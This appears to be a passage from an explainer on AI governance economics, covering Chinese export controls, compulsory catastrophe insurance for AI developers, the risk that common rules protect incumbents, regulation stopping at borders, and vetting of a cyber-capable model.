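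If the final version of China's draft export controls kept the strongest Chinese models from being published as open weights, American developers would lose fewer customers when they restricted their own models. Controls that covered only other technology would do little to slow customers' switch to Chinese models.

Compulsory insurance would make firms pay for the risk they create. In the example, the expensive restriction would cut the fair premium for full cover from $20 billion a year to $4 billion. It would also cut the firm's profit before the premium to $4 billion, so the firm would just break even. With the restriction that costs 5% of benefits, the firm would keep $5.5 billion after paying the premium.

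Full insurance cover is unrealistic, but partial cover could still change the firm's choice. The firm refuses the expensive restriction because it would reduce profit by $4.8 billion more than it would reduce expected losses. For lower premiums to make up that difference, the law would have to require about $6 trillion of cover for harm to others, which is 20,000 times what OpenAI reportedly held in 2025.

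Trout favours a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine accidents. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, would provide the cover. A single insurer would not have to underprice the risk to win customers, as some insurers have done in other markets. Joint ownership would also give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since all would share the losses. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer that covers only its parent company, because that would leave the risk with the developer.

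### Objections to common rules

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fixed costs make this plausible. An audit that cost $50 million a year would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a startup that earned $100 million. A rule could exempt small developers until their models reached a dangerous level of capability, but they would then face the full cost at once.

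Protecting incumbents might also reduce the danger. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. But customers would probably pay higher prices and a few companies would gain more power, and the model includes neither effect. Developers that agree to slow down could also use their meetings to limit competition in other ways. Gan suggests that antitrust authorities distinguish agreements on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output.

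Rules also stop at borders. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete one another. If only American developers have to follow a rule, foreign ones can supply what they withhold, which leaves American developers in the same position as a single cautious firm. A lag of about four months suggests that an American rule could delay a capability for roughly that long before foreign open-weight models began to undo the benefit. The delay might last longer if foreign developers depend on American models for ideas and training data, because slowing American developers would then slow them too.

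The same imbalance can hurt defenders. In the earlier example of a cyber model, vetting let through 90% of the defensive work and 20% of the misuse, which lowered the yearly risk by 0.07 percentage points compared with unrestricted sales. If attackers can use an open-weight model for three-quarters of the misuse that vetting blocks, total misuse rises to 80% of what it would be without vetting, and the reduction in risk shrinks to 0.01 percentage points. Blocking another 10% of the defensive work would then cancel the benefit. A common rule on cyber capabilities therefore needs to cover the models attackers would switch to, or approve defenders almost without delay.
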